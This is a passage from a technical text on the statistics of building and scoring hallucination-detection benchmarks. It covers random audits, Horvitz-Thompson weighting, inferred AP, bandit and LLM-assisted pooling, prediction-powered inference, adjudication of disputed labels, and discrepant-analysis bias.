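In the pooling example, judges have read the 88 sections that A, B or the annotators flagged, and confirmed 76 errors. The other 912 sections contain 24 more errors, but all 912 are labeled clean. Suppose the judges now read 228 of the 912, picked at random. Each section has a one-in-four chance of selection, so each error they find counts as four. On average they will find six, which gives an estimate of 24.

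This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. An item with selection probability p gets a weight of 1/p, and

estimated number of errors = the sum of 1/p over all the errors that judges found.

The estimate is unbiased because an error adds 1/p to the sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is p × 1/p, or 1. The probabilities can differ between items, as long as the developer knows them and no possible error has a probability of zero. Ordinary pooling violates the second condition because unflagged text has no chance of selection, and no weight can correct this. With the random audit, pool sections have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 4, so the estimated total is 76 + 4 × 6, or 100.

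Unbiased estimates are right on average, but individual estimates vary because one sample might contain three errors and another nine. The developer would therefore report 24 missed errors, with a 95% margin of about 16. Detector A found 70 errors, so its estimated recall is 70%, with a range of about 60% to 84%. Its recall was 92% when calculated from the pooled labels alone.

The same 228 judgments can be used to score a detector that didn't exist when the judges made them. C flagged 53 of the errors in the pool. If the sample happens to include four of the 17 errors that C found outside it, we estimate that C found 53 + 4 × 4, or 69, errors, which gives a precision of 86% and a recall of 69%. Both are close to the true values, although nobody has judged most of C's unmatched flags. Schnabel, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) recommend sampling partly because it avoids pool bias. However,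 sampling adds random error, and C's estimated precision of 86% has a margin of about 17 points.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The pool and the audit together cost 316 judgments. The developer could have spent them in other ways.

| Sections judged | Margin on the total number of errors | Margin on A's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 316 drawn at random from all 1,000 | ±27 | ±11 points |
| All 88 in the pool and 228 others | ±16 | none |
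| 44 from the pool and 272 others | ±16 | ±7 points |

Precision can be measured from flagged text alone, but measuring recall also requires finding the errors in unflagged text. Sampling the two groups separately is better than sampling from all the text at once, because a simple random sample leaves the number of flagged sections to chance.

The best split for counting errors allocates judgments in proportion to each group's size times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of the group's items that are errors. This product is 88 × 0.34, or about 30, for the pool and 912 × 0.16, or about 146, for the rest, so the pool should get roughly a sixth of the judgments, or 54 of the 316. But this split barely reduces the margin, so judging all the flags is usually more sensible because it also gives an exact precision.

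A better approach is to use any available clue about where the missed errors are. C flagged 27 sections outside the pool, 17 of them correctly. If the judges read all 27 and use their other 201 judgments on a sample of the remaining 885, the margin on the total falls from 16 to about 10, and they learn C's precision exactly. A cheap LLM screen could serve the same purpose. It doesn't have to be accurate, because the judges also sample the sections it doesn't flag and can estimate how many errors it misses.

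The formula can mislead when few errors are left, though. Only seven are left in those 885 sections, and about one in six samples of 201 sections would contain none of them. The formula would then estimate that no errors are left, with a margin of zero. An exact calculation, however, shows that finding no errors in such a sample would rule out 12 or more missed errors with 95% confidence, but not five or ten.

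The opposite problem arises when a design gives some text a very low chance of being selected. If judges read only 1% of a group, each error they find there counts as 100, so finding or missing a single error can decide the result.

### Sampling in search-engine evaluation

Retrieval researchers adopted sampling in 2006 because judging whole pools had become expensive. In *Inferred AP*, Yilmaz and Aslam start from the fact that average precision is the expected result, or long-run average, of a random experiment. Each trial selects one of a topic's relevant documents at random, finds its rank, k, in the system's results, and then selects a random rank from 1 to k. The result is 1 if the document at that second rank is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

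A random sample of the pool is enough to estimate this. For a relevant document at rank k, let d be the number of documents above it that are in the pool. Let r and n be the numbers of those that judges sampled and found relevant and not relevant. Then

estimated precision at rank k = 1/k + (d/k) × r/(r + n).

The first term is the chance of picking the relevant document. The second is the chance of picking a pool document ranked above it, times the estimated share of those documents that are relevant. Suppose a relevant document is at rank 10 and eight of the nine documents above it are in the pool. If judges have read four of the eight and found three relevant, the estimate is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.7. Inferred average precision is the mean of these estimates over the relevant documents in the sample, counting zero for any that the system didn't retrieve.

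Yilmaz and Aslam tested the measure on TREC-8 by keeping only a random sample of its judgments. The table compares it with bpref, which ignores unjudged documents. The error is the typical (root-mean-square) difference from the MAP computed with all the judgments.

| Judgments kept | Error, inferred AP | Error, bpref | Tau, inferred AP | Tau, bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
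| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Inferred AP is much closer to the true scores, but bpref was never meant to estimate them. For ranking systems, the advantage is small.

The method also assumes that everything outside the pool is irrelevant. It reduces the work of judging a pool but doesn't make the pool more complete. In the running example, judges would read some of the 88 flagged sections and find none of the 24 errors among the other 912. Reducing pool bias requires an audit that includes items outside the pool.

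*A statistical method for system evaluation using incomplete judgments* (2006) introduced statAP, a related measure that also uses random sampling and gives unbiased estimates of the standard measures. It samples some documents with higher probability than others and corrects for this with weights. A 2008 extension of inferred AP similarly divides the pool into layers by rank and judges a larger share of the documents in the top layers. In the slides *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees warns that the quality of these estimates varies widely with the exact sampling plan, and describes the resulting collections as fair to the systems that contributed but possibly less reusable for others.

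### Following the systems that find the most

Judges can use their earlier judgments to choose what to read next, rather than fixing the sample in advance. Bandit methods do this by drawing more documents from the search systems whose results have most often been judged relevant, while occasionally trying the others. In simulations on old collections, these methods needed far fewer judgments than pooling to find the same number of relevant documents.

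TREC's 2017 Common Core track was the first to build a new collection this way, with 30,030 judgments on 50 topics and about 1.8 million news articles. Voorhees (2018) found the result disappointing in *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques*. A large share of the known relevant documents appeared in only one team's results, and on 21 topics more than a third of the judged documents were relevant, which suggests that many more relevant documents remained unjudged.

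A bandit can be unfair even to systems that contributed. Voorhees compared a bandit with a rank-based random sample, each using an average of 300 judgments per topic. When systems were ranked by MAP, the bandit's labels reproduced the full ranking slightly better, with a tau of 0.980 against 0.961. But when they were ranked by precision in the top ten results, the bandit's tau was 0.937 and one system fell 11 places, while the random sample's tau was 0.999 and no system fell more than one place.

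For example, one topic had 324 known relevant documents, more than the judges could read. A single run had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, so the bandit kept choosing documents from it, and a third of the documents labeled relevant came from that run. Other systems had found different relevant documents that nobody judged. Voorhees concludes that a collection needs an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if judges could find a larger set.

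The same could happen to hallucination labels. Judges confirm about nine in ten flags from A and B, so a bandit would select those flags for judging first. It would record many errors for little money, but they would be the errors that A and B are good at finding.

Adaptive selection doesn't always do this much damage. TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks judged the top ten documents from every run, then used a model trained on those judgments to suggest more. When researchers left out one team's runs from the start, the model usually recovered the relevant documents that team would have contributed. Only one of 5,760 such tests gave a tau below 0.92. The initial pools probably helped, since they gave every system a fair share of judgments before the model was used.

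### Asking people about the items an LLM finds hard

Adaptive selection can also use an LLM's judgments. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) describes LARA, a method in which an LLM first estimates the probability of each relevance grade for every document. A person then judges the document whose two most likely grades have the closest probabilities. LARA uses that judgment to recalibrate the LLM's probabilities, which may be consistently too high or too low, and then picks the next document. When the budget runs out, the recalibrated LLM labels the remaining documents.

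With human judgments for one in 32 of TREC-8's documents, LARA's system ranking had a tau of 0.889 with the full human ranking. An ordinary shallow pool with the same number of judgments gave 0.790, and the LLM's labels alone gave 0.788. The largest fall for any system was 36 places with LARA and 99 with the LLM alone. LARA's advantage shrinks as more documents are judged, and with half of them judged, ordinary pooling did slightly better. On TREC-COVID, the LLM's labels alone gave a tau of 0.950, which LARA raised only to 0.955.

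Most of the gain on TREC-8 seems to come from the recalibration. When Takehi and colleagues sent people the documents the LLM was least sure of but left its other labels unchanged, tau was only 0.802. Picking the documents at random, again without recalibration, gave 0.792. They didn't test a random sample with recalibration, which might have done nearly as well as LARA.

Another problem with using LARA to score detectors is that people never see the items on which the LLM is confident but wrong. Those are the mistakes that a detector built on the same LLM is most likely to repeat. Because LARA doesn't select items at random, its human judgments can't be reweighted to give an unbiased estimate of the mistakes that remain. A developer who uses LARA should keep part of the budget for judging a random sample of the items the LLM labelled.

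Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, fine-tune a separate classifier for each topic on a small number of one person's judgments, and use it only to label that topic's unjudged documents. With 128 judgments per topic, this gave more reliable rankings than counting unjudged documents as not relevant. Such a classifier is also less likely to make the same mistakes as a general LLM judge, because it is trained on one person's judgments of one topic.

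The approach would be hard to apply to hallucinations because few benchmarks have enough text about a single source to train a classifier for that source. Gienapp and colleagues chose topics with at least 50 or 100 relevant documents, whereas an answer in MDHJudgments has about eight sections.

### Reading everything when errors are rare

Labels are cleanest when people read without help from detectors, but this is very expensive when hallucinations are rare. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for false claims in reviews of scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it contains. Two experts read 1,161 human-written reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations, or one for every 58 reviews.

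Even that much reading gives only a rough estimate of recall. A version of Qwen3-32B that Lin and colleagues trained for the task found all 20, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 83% to 100% for Qwen and 62% to 97% for Claude, so their true recalls could be similar. False alarm rates are much easier to compare because they are measured on 1,141 clean reviews. Qwen flagged 22.1% of them and Claude flagged 0.3%, so Qwen's precision was about 7% and Claude's about 85%.

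In a separate check, the experts read 200 consecutive flags that the trained detector had raised on a larger set of NeurIPS reviews, and confirmed 11 as hallucinations. That is one for every 18 flags, about a third of the work. But the experts can't find what the detector missed by reading only its flags.

The experts could have read far fewer reviews by combining the two methods. Qwen flagged 272 of the 1,161 reviews. Reading those and a random quarter of the other 889 would have taken 494 readings, less than half as many. The experts would still have found all 20 hallucinations among the flagged reviews. If they had found none in the random quarter, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the detector had missed no more than ten, so its recall was at least 67%. Reading every review supports a stronger claim.

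No sampling design can make up for errors that the people reading the sample overlook. The experts recorded 252 of Qwen's flags as false alarms because they had found nothing wrong when they read those reviews themselves. If they missed errors as often as the annotators of medical answers did, some of those flags are correct. A random audit estimates how many errors its readers would find in all the text, and this matches the true number only if they read very carefully.

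### Reading only what detectors dispute

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) made the opposite choice in *FaithBench*, reasoning that human effort is wasted on hallucinations that every detector catches. They ran five detectors on summaries from ten LLMs, grouping the ten summaries of each source passage. They kept the 115 groups with the most disputed summaries, at least seven in each, and removed passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, then labelled the remaining 660 summaries.

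Detectors did badly on this benchmark. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on clean ones) ranged from 45% to 58%, while guessing would give 50%.

Selecting summaries on which detectors disagree explains much of why their scores are low. Suppose two detectors are each right about 90% of 1,000 summaries and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on about 180. On each of those, one detector is right and the other is wrong, so their accuracies on the disputed set must add up to 100%. Two equally accurate detectors would therefore each score about 50% on that set, however good they are. With five detectors, the accuracies don't have to add up to a fixed total, and FaithBench also includes some summaries on which all five agreed, but the selection still lowers scores.

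Detectors that Bao and colleagues didn't use to select the summaries provide a fairer test, and they did only slightly better, with an average balanced accuracy of 54% compared with 51% for the five used in the selection. However, several are closely related to those five, such as GPT-4-Turbo and another version of the same company's detector. The results show that these summaries are hard for many kinds of detectors. They can't show how often the detectors are wrong on ordinary summaries, and Bao and colleagues warn that the detectors may also rank differently on those.

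Humans can compare the accuracy of two detectors by judging only the items on which the detectors disagree. When both give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item can't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the detectors disagree on 180 of 1,000 summaries, and judges side with the first on 100 and the second on 80, the first is more accurate by 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. To learn whether the accuracies are 91% and 89% or 71% and 69%, the judges would also need to read a random sample of the other 820 summaries.

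Selecting only disputed items also misses mistakes that every detector makes. If all five detectors label an unfaithful summary as faithful, it looks like an easy case. A person will see it only if some undisputed items are also selected at random.

### Precision changes with the share of hallucinations

Selecting items also changes how common hallucinations are among them, and precision depends heavily on that. Let π be the share of items that are hallucinated, t the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and f the share of clean items that it flags. Then

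precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data, where an official calendar shows which detections are real. Their detector looked for sudden price moves caused by economic announcements, and they ran it on three sets of dates.

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
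| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18% |

The formula predicts a precision of 17.7% on the third set, close to the actual 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would give about 95%. Huang and colleagues add that a test set made up almost entirely of real events provides almost no information about false alarms, because it has hardly any non-events that could trigger one.

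Using the detector's measured hit rate on each set of dates helped their prediction. That rate also varied: it was 90% at the Federal Reserve meetings and about two-thirds on the other dates. A developer who applies a hallucination detector to new text won't know its hit rate or false-alarm rate there.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin and colleagues report that a trained Qwen detector's precision fell from 87% on their benchmark, where about half of the reviews contained a planted error, to about 7% on real reviews, where 1.7% contained a hallucination. If the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate had stayed the same, the formula would give a precision of about 10% on real reviews. The rarity of real hallucinations therefore accounts for most of the fall, and a higher false-alarm rate on real reviews accounts for the rest.

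A benchmark might deliberately include many flagged or disputed items, which can skew a detector's measured precision. If its builders publish each item's selection probability, anyone can reweight the results to match the original mix of items. This corrects the skew for a developer when the sample comes from the text that developer cares about. Without those probabilities, precision measured on the selected items applies only to them.

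### Correcting a judge with a random human sample

An LLM judge can label every item cheaply, while people can label a few items well. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

estimate = the average judge label over all items + the average of (human label − judge label) over a random sample.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 chatbot answers and finds 80% of them correct. People then label a random 200 of these answers. They reject 24 that the judge accepted and accept four that it rejected. The average difference is (4 − 24)/200, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70%.

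The random sample measures the judge's average error directly, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. A better judge only makes the estimate more precise. Here the margin of error is about 5.0 points, compared with 6.4 for the 200 human labels alone. Getting the same margin without the judge would take about 320 human labels.

The sample should come from the same model's answers, as Valjakka and colleagues' counts show. Correcting for GPT-5.4's error rates on other models' answers gave a hallucination rate of 62% for the Mistral answers, compared with 51% in the human labels. With human labels for a random 100 of the 300 Mistral answers, prediction-powered inference would give 51% on average, with a margin of about 7 points. The 100 human labels alone would have a margin of about 8 points, so the judge improves precision only slightly.

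The method can also score detectors by counting how often a detector agrees with the judge and correcting the result with the human sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the judge and both detectors were right 87% of the time. The matching detector agrees with the judge on every answer, so its apparent accuracy is 100%. Among 200 random answers, people would find the detector wrong on about 26, which lowers the estimate by 13 points to 87%. The independent detector agrees with the judge on only 78% of answers, and the same sample raises its estimate by 9 points, also to 87%. By contrast, the Rogan-Gladen correction gave the matching detector a precision of 129%.

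The method saves fewer human labels in this use. With the basic formula, neither estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. A later version of the method multiplies the judge's labels by a factor chosen to minimise the error. For the independent detector, in a large benchmark, this makes the estimate about as precise as one from 300 human labels alone. For the matching detector, the judge's labels add nothing, because they are the same as the detector's output.

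Florian Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Many detectors are prompted LLMs about as accurate as the judges that label the benchmarks, so this limit probably applies to them. The savings can be larger when the judge is clearly more accurate than the detector.

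The sample that people label can favor some items over others. In active testing, which Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2021, items on which the tested model is likely to be wrong have a higher chance of selection, and weights remove the resulting bias. The same idea works for a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge of the 10,000 answers is unsure about 2,000 of them and wrong on 40% of those, but wrong on only 7.5% of the rest. An ordinary sample of 200 would include about 40 of the unsure answers. Raising that to about 70 would cut the margin from about 5.0 points to 4.5. The gain is modest because finding the judge's rarer mistakes among the other 8,000 answers still takes most of the sample.

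## Adjudicating disputed labels and judging new finds

In the running example, judges reviewed 88 flagged sections without error, but real adjudicators make mistakes and often disagree. How a benchmark builder organises the review also affects which detectors gain from it. A careful review has six steps.

1. Collect every passage that at least one annotator or detector flagged, and use detectors that work in different ways.
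2. Merge flags that concern the same claim. If one detector marks "100 passengers and 5 crew" and another marks only "100 passengers", the adjudicators should judge one error, or it will count twice.
3. Hide who flagged each passage, and mix in some passages that nobody flagged. Adjudicators who know that every passage is suspect will expect to find errors.
4. Ask each adjudicator for a first verdict, then have them look for evidence and save the source.
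5. Show them the reasons for the flags and ask for a final verdict. They should be free to change their minds in either direction.
6. Record both verdicts, how serious the error is and how sure the adjudicator was. Send doubtful cases to a second person, and mark a case as unresolved if the two still disagree.

The review of MDHJudgments, the medical dataset, shows why step 5 matters. Cecil and Freedman asked their medical experts to reconsider a section only if the experts had found no error in it or had wanted to do more research. The experts were told on the form to assume that the earlier reviewers' comments were correct. Reading the comments could therefore lead them to mark more errors but would rarely lead them to remove any.

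When the experts wanted more research on a section, they read the comments instead, and then reported an error in all but two of those sections. The fact-checkers did the research they wanted, and reported an error in about two-thirds of those cases and no error in about a quarter. The two groups may have been unsure about different sections, but the difference in error rates suggests that some of the experts' labels repeat comments that a search would have contradicted.

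When a chatbot invents a study, evidence of the error can be hard to find, because nobody publishes a page saying that the study doesn't exist. The fact-checkers could therefore report a claim as an error if they found no evidence for it, which they did in 9% of their judgments. Cecil and Freedman asked them to explain what they had searched for, so that others could judge whether the search was thorough.

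### How often adjudicators agree

Most sections in MDHJudgments had one adjudicator of each kind, but Cecil and Freedman gave some to two.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with two adjudicators | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both found no error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

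The experts' 81% agreement is barely better than chance. They reported an error in 89% of these judgments, and two people reporting errors at random at that rate would agree 80% of the time. These sections were all disputed, and adjudicators would probably agree more often on ordinary ones, so the low alphas don't make the labels worthless. The experts' alpha is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27.

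Verdicts of "no error" were the least reliable. Of the 26 that experts gave in these sections, the other expert contradicted 22 (85%). Of the 104 that fact-checkers gave, the other fact-checker contradicted 66 (63%). When an expert said a section had an error, the other expert contradicted the verdict only 11% of the time. For fact-checkers, the rate was 22%.

When an adjudicator rejects a flag, it counts as a false alarm and lowers the detector's measured precision. For most sections, only one person made that decision, so a second opinion is most useful on rejected flags. However, if the second adjudicator sees only rejected flags, the review can add confirmed errors but never remove any, so the builder should also send a random sample of the confirmed errors.

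Experts and fact-checkers agreed 73% of the time. When they disagreed, the expert was about twice as likely as the fact-checker to be the one who saw an error. The two groups had different instructions and sources of knowledge, so benchmark developers should report which kind of adjudicator produced their labels.

### Combining several votes

Benchmark builders often settle disagreements by majority vote, which discards errors that most annotators overlook. Suppose three annotators each find a random fifth of the 100 errors in the running example. Together they find about 49, but a majority vote would keep only the roughly 10 that at least two of them found, half as many as a single annotator finds.

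Voting works better once someone has pointed out the passage to judge. The annotators Chen and colleagues trained for TRIVIA+ had to label every sentence, and individually they were 77% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. It therefore makes sense to collect every passage anyone flags and vote only on whether each is an error.

In their first round, Chen and colleagues added annotators only when the first two disagreed. This saves money but doesn't catch mistakes that the first two share. At the annotator accuracy Chen and colleagues measured during training, about one in nine of the labels that two annotators agreed on would be wrong.

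The Dawid-Skene model (1979) estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing the correct labels. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In a simple version with two possible labels, an annotator with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time therefore gets slightly more weight than five annotators combined who are each right 60% of the time.

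Chen and colleagues used the model to identify weak annotators and dropped several after the first round. They had three people label each item in the remaining two-thirds of the data and took the final labels from unweighted majority votes. On items with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.46, which they call fair to good.

The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If four annotators miss the same subtle errors and a fifth finds them, the fifth appears to be raising false alarms, so the model would give the most careful reader less weight. A builder might even remove that person. Before dropping an annotator who often disagrees with the rest, the builder should check some of that person's marks against the evidence.

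### Reviewing only the disagreements

Reviewing only the items on which a detector and the existing labels disagree takes less work than reviewing every item, and it looks fair because the reviewers can side with either one. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis and use it when the established test for a disease is unreliable. They run the old and new tests on every specimen, use a third test wherever the results differ, and then score the new test against the revised results.

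*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticised researchers who had evaluated DNA tests for chlamydia this way. The method makes the new test look more accurate than it is, even if the third test is perfect.

In the running example, detector A and the annotators disagree on 72 sections. A flagged 66 that the annotators left unmarked, 56 of which contain an error, and missed six errors that the annotators marked. If reviewers judged all 72 sections correctly, A's measured precision would rise from 17.5% to its true value of 87.5%. But its measured recall would rise from 70%, which was already correct, to 92%, because the 24 errors that both A and the annotators missed are in sections on which they agree, and nobody reviews those.

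Reviewing only the cases where a detector disagrees with the labels can raise its scores but never lower them. Each disagreement initially counts against the detector, and reviewers can only leave it that way or change it to a success. If they decide that a false alarm was a real hallucination, both precision and recall rise. If they decide that a supposed miss was clean text, recall rises. They never see the cases where the detector and the labels agree, so they can't find successes that should count as mistakes.

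Reviewing a detector's disagreements with the annotators can inflate its measured recall even if the detector is useless. A detector that flagged 80 sections at random would find about eight of the 100 errors, for a true recall of 8%. After a perfect review of its disagreements, the reference would contain about 26 errors, and the detector's measured recall would be about 30%.

The bias can be worse if the third test works like the new one. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes four studies that used PCR, a method of copying DNA, to settle disagreements about a new test also based on PCR. As expected, when only the new test found a pathogen, the PCR check generally supported it. When only the standard methods found one, the check more often supported them, so its results did not always favour the new test. The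 equivalent in hallucination detection is using GPT-5 to settle disagreements between human annotators and a detector built on GPT-5.

Test developers differ in how they use such results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* followed up 62 disagreements and could not resolve 34. It used the other 28 to revise the new test's score, raising its positive agreement, the medical counterpart of recall, to 95.3%. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, the third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers reported this figure but did not change their results, because they had retested only the disputed specimens. Benchmark builders could publish a detector's scores on both the original and the revised labels.

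### Two reviews of disputed hallucination labels

Yu and colleagues used a similar design for RAGTruth-Enhance. An LLM auditor flagged the 1,546 responses on which its judgments differed from RAGTruth's labels. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and discussed their disagreements, which left fewer than 0.5% of cases in dispute. They kept the original labels for the other 1,129 responses.

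Unlike in most discrepant analyses, the researchers also checked a random sample of 70 agreed cases. They found that more than 98% were right, which suggests one mistake at most. One mistake in 70 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%, or about 87 of the 1,129 responses. The revised labels contain roughly 1,600 hallucinated responses, so even 87 more would add only about 5%. Checking 300 responses and finding four mistakes would have lowered the upper limit to about 3.4%, with little work compared with the 1,546 responses they had already reviewed.

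The 70 checks can't reveal errors that the researchers themselves would overlook. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 both as the number of responses the auditor flagged and as the number whose labels differ from the originals. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed the labels of every response the auditor flagged. The auditor may have been very accurate, but its judgments may also have influenced the reviewers.

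The same researchers built RT4CHART, the detector that ranks first on these labels, with an F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.72 for the next best. Its first place doesn't depend on their labels, because it has a larger lead on RAGTruth++, which Blue Guardrails labelled, with 0.78 compared with 0.42 for the next best.

The labels do affect which version of RT4CHART looks better. The version using GPT-4o mini scores 0.85 on RAGTruth-Enhance and 0.78 on RAGTruth++, while the version using GLM-4.7 scores 0.80 and 0.89. The GLM version flags almost every hallucinated response in both datasets but raises more apparent false alarms on RAGTruth-Enhance. Some of these may be real errors that RAGTruth-Enhance still labels as clean. The annotators of RAGTruth++ may also have been stricter, or its responses may contain more hallucinations, which would raise the precision of any detector that flags many responses.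 Adjudicators could help separate these explanations by reviewing a sample of the GLM version's flags that match no label.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits long answers into individual facts and checks each one with Google searches. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen disagreements and found SAFE right in 76.

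This is good evidence that SAFE was more accurate than those annotators. SAFE and the annotators disagreed on 28% of the facts, and the annotators could have been right in at most 24% of those disagreements, so SAFE's accuracy was at least about 15 percentage points higher. But the review doesn't establish how accurate either was. If every label they agreed on was right, SAFE's accuracy was about 93% and the annotators' was at most 79%. If a tenth of those labels were wrong, the figures would be about 86% and 72%. Only a random audit of the facts they agreed on could show how many of those labels were wrong.

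### Editing a model's labels

Adjudicators can work faster if they correct an LLM's labels instead of starting from scratch, but the labels may influence their decisions. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. Human judges read sentences from AI-generated answers alongside the first passage each sentence cited, and decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. They labelled 22 topics from scratch and 14 others with GPT-4o's label visible.

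The judges gave the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of the sentences when working from scratch and for 72% when they could see its label. Some of this gap could be due to the different topics used in the two conditions. The rest could be because the judges accepted labels they would otherwise have rejected, or because seeing GPT-4o's label helped them notice things they would have missed. Thakur and colleagues found that people often overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a visible "full support" label might prompt them to look again. To measure the label's influence, an experimenter could show it for a random half of the sentences on every topic.

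Thakur and colleagues then had another person relabel 537 of the disagreements from scratch. The new labels matched GPT-4o's more often than the original judge's.

| | Same label as GPT-4o | Same label as the original judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge worked from scratch | 51% | 31% |
| Original judge saw GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% |

In the second row, the original judges had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, but the new judge still agreed with GPT-4o more often. The researchers conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for this task. The evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only disagreements and relies on one new judge, who was also more lenient. The new judge chose "full support" for half of these sentences, while the original judges had chosen "no support" for 47%.

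The researchers also had another LLM, Llama-3.1 405B, label the same disputed sentences. Its Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 on the from-scratch topics, compared with 0.29 for the new human judge. If they had used Llama to settle the disagreements, GPT-4o would have looked much better.

A more restrictive form of editing shows people only what the model selected. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), one procedure discarded every passage the UMBRELA judge had labelled not relevant, then showed people the remaining passages with UMBRELA's labels. They could correct its false alarms but could not find relevant passages it had missed. The same problem arises when adjudicators see only the text an LLM has marked as hallucinated.

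### When to keep graded labels

Detectors usually need a yes-or-no label, but converting a graded judgment into one can hide what people disagree about. The topics that Thakur and colleagues' judges labelled from scratch contain 6,742 sentences.

| | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

If anything less than full support counts as a hallucination, the rate is 59% using human labels and 54% using GPT-4o's. If only "no support" counts, the rates are 35% and 18%. The main difference is that people often labeled sentences "no support" when GPT-4o labeled them "partial support". With three labels, they agreed on 56% of the sentences. Merging "partial support" with either of the other two labels raises agreement to about 74%, even though the original judgments are unchanged.

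Benchmark builders should keep graded labels when a statement is partly right or when some errors matter more than others. The medical experts in MDHJudgments distinguished errors that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding from minor ones, such as a small discrepancy in a study's results. Developers can use these grades to measure recall on serious errors separately, since a detector that finds 90% of the minor errors but 30% of the serious ones would be a poor safeguard.

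Unresolved cases also need their own label. Cecil and Freedman left sections out of the reference when adjudicators of the same kind disagreed about them. This avoids an arbitrary decision but probably makes the benchmark easier, since detectors are likely to struggle with the same sections. In a separate analysis, they gave such sections a fractional value, such as 0.33 if one of three adjudicators saw an error. A builder could also score each detector twice, counting unresolved cases first as errors and then as clean. If the ranking stays the same, the disputes don't affect that comparison.

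### Judging a new detector's flags

Adjudication can continue after a benchmark is published. The developer can have people review a new detector's unjudged flags before scoring it, instead of counting those flags as false alarms. In the pooling example, reviewing detector C's unjudged flags raises the number of errors in the reference from 76 to 93.

| | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
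|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 75% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| B | 24% | 19% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| C | 70% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.81 |

A and C now tie. Their measured recall is still slightly above the true 70% because no detector or annotator found the remaining seven errors.

A's score changed even though nobody reviewed its flags again. If the developer had compared C's new F1 of 0.81 with A's published 0.90, C would still have looked worse. Benchmark maintainers therefore have to rescore every earlier detector whenever the reference grows, so they need to keep each detector's original output.

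Adding newly found errors to the reference doesn't change an earlier detector's precision if people have already judged all of its flags. Recall falls by the same proportion for all such detectors, so their order on recall stays the same, but their order on F1 can change. Suppose one detector made 92 flags, 70 of them correct, and another made 67, 60 of them correct. With 76 errors in the reference, the second has the higher F1, at 0.839 to 0.833. With 93, the first leads by 0.757 to 0.750, because finding more errors now matters more than raising fewer false alarms.

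Nelson and colleagues expanded their pool of search results this way, which removed all 19 ranking errors as measured by their own LLM judge's labels. To test whether the order in which systems joined the pool mattered, they added their 11 systems in 500 random orders on each of four datasets. On two datasets, no pair of systems changed places as the pool grew. On the financial questions in FiQA, at least one pair changed places in more than half of the orders, but the final scores of the main pair involved differed by only 0.000014. No pair whose final scores differed by more than 0.001 changed places.

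The cost falls as the pool grows, because new systems mostly return documents the judge has already seen. Nelson and colleagues used the method to compare 62 versions of a search system for financial news, starting with five and adding the rest over four weeks. The final pool had 766,350 judgments, about a fifth of what separate evaluations would have needed, and cost about $800.

Human judgments of medical claims cost far more, but fewer would be needed. A new GPT-5 run on MDHJudgments raises roughly 100 flags that match no error in the expert labels, compared with 834 sections in the original pool, and the experts have already rejected some of those flags. For a hallucination benchmark, paying people to judge the remaining flags is safer than using an LLM, which may share the new detector's mistakes.

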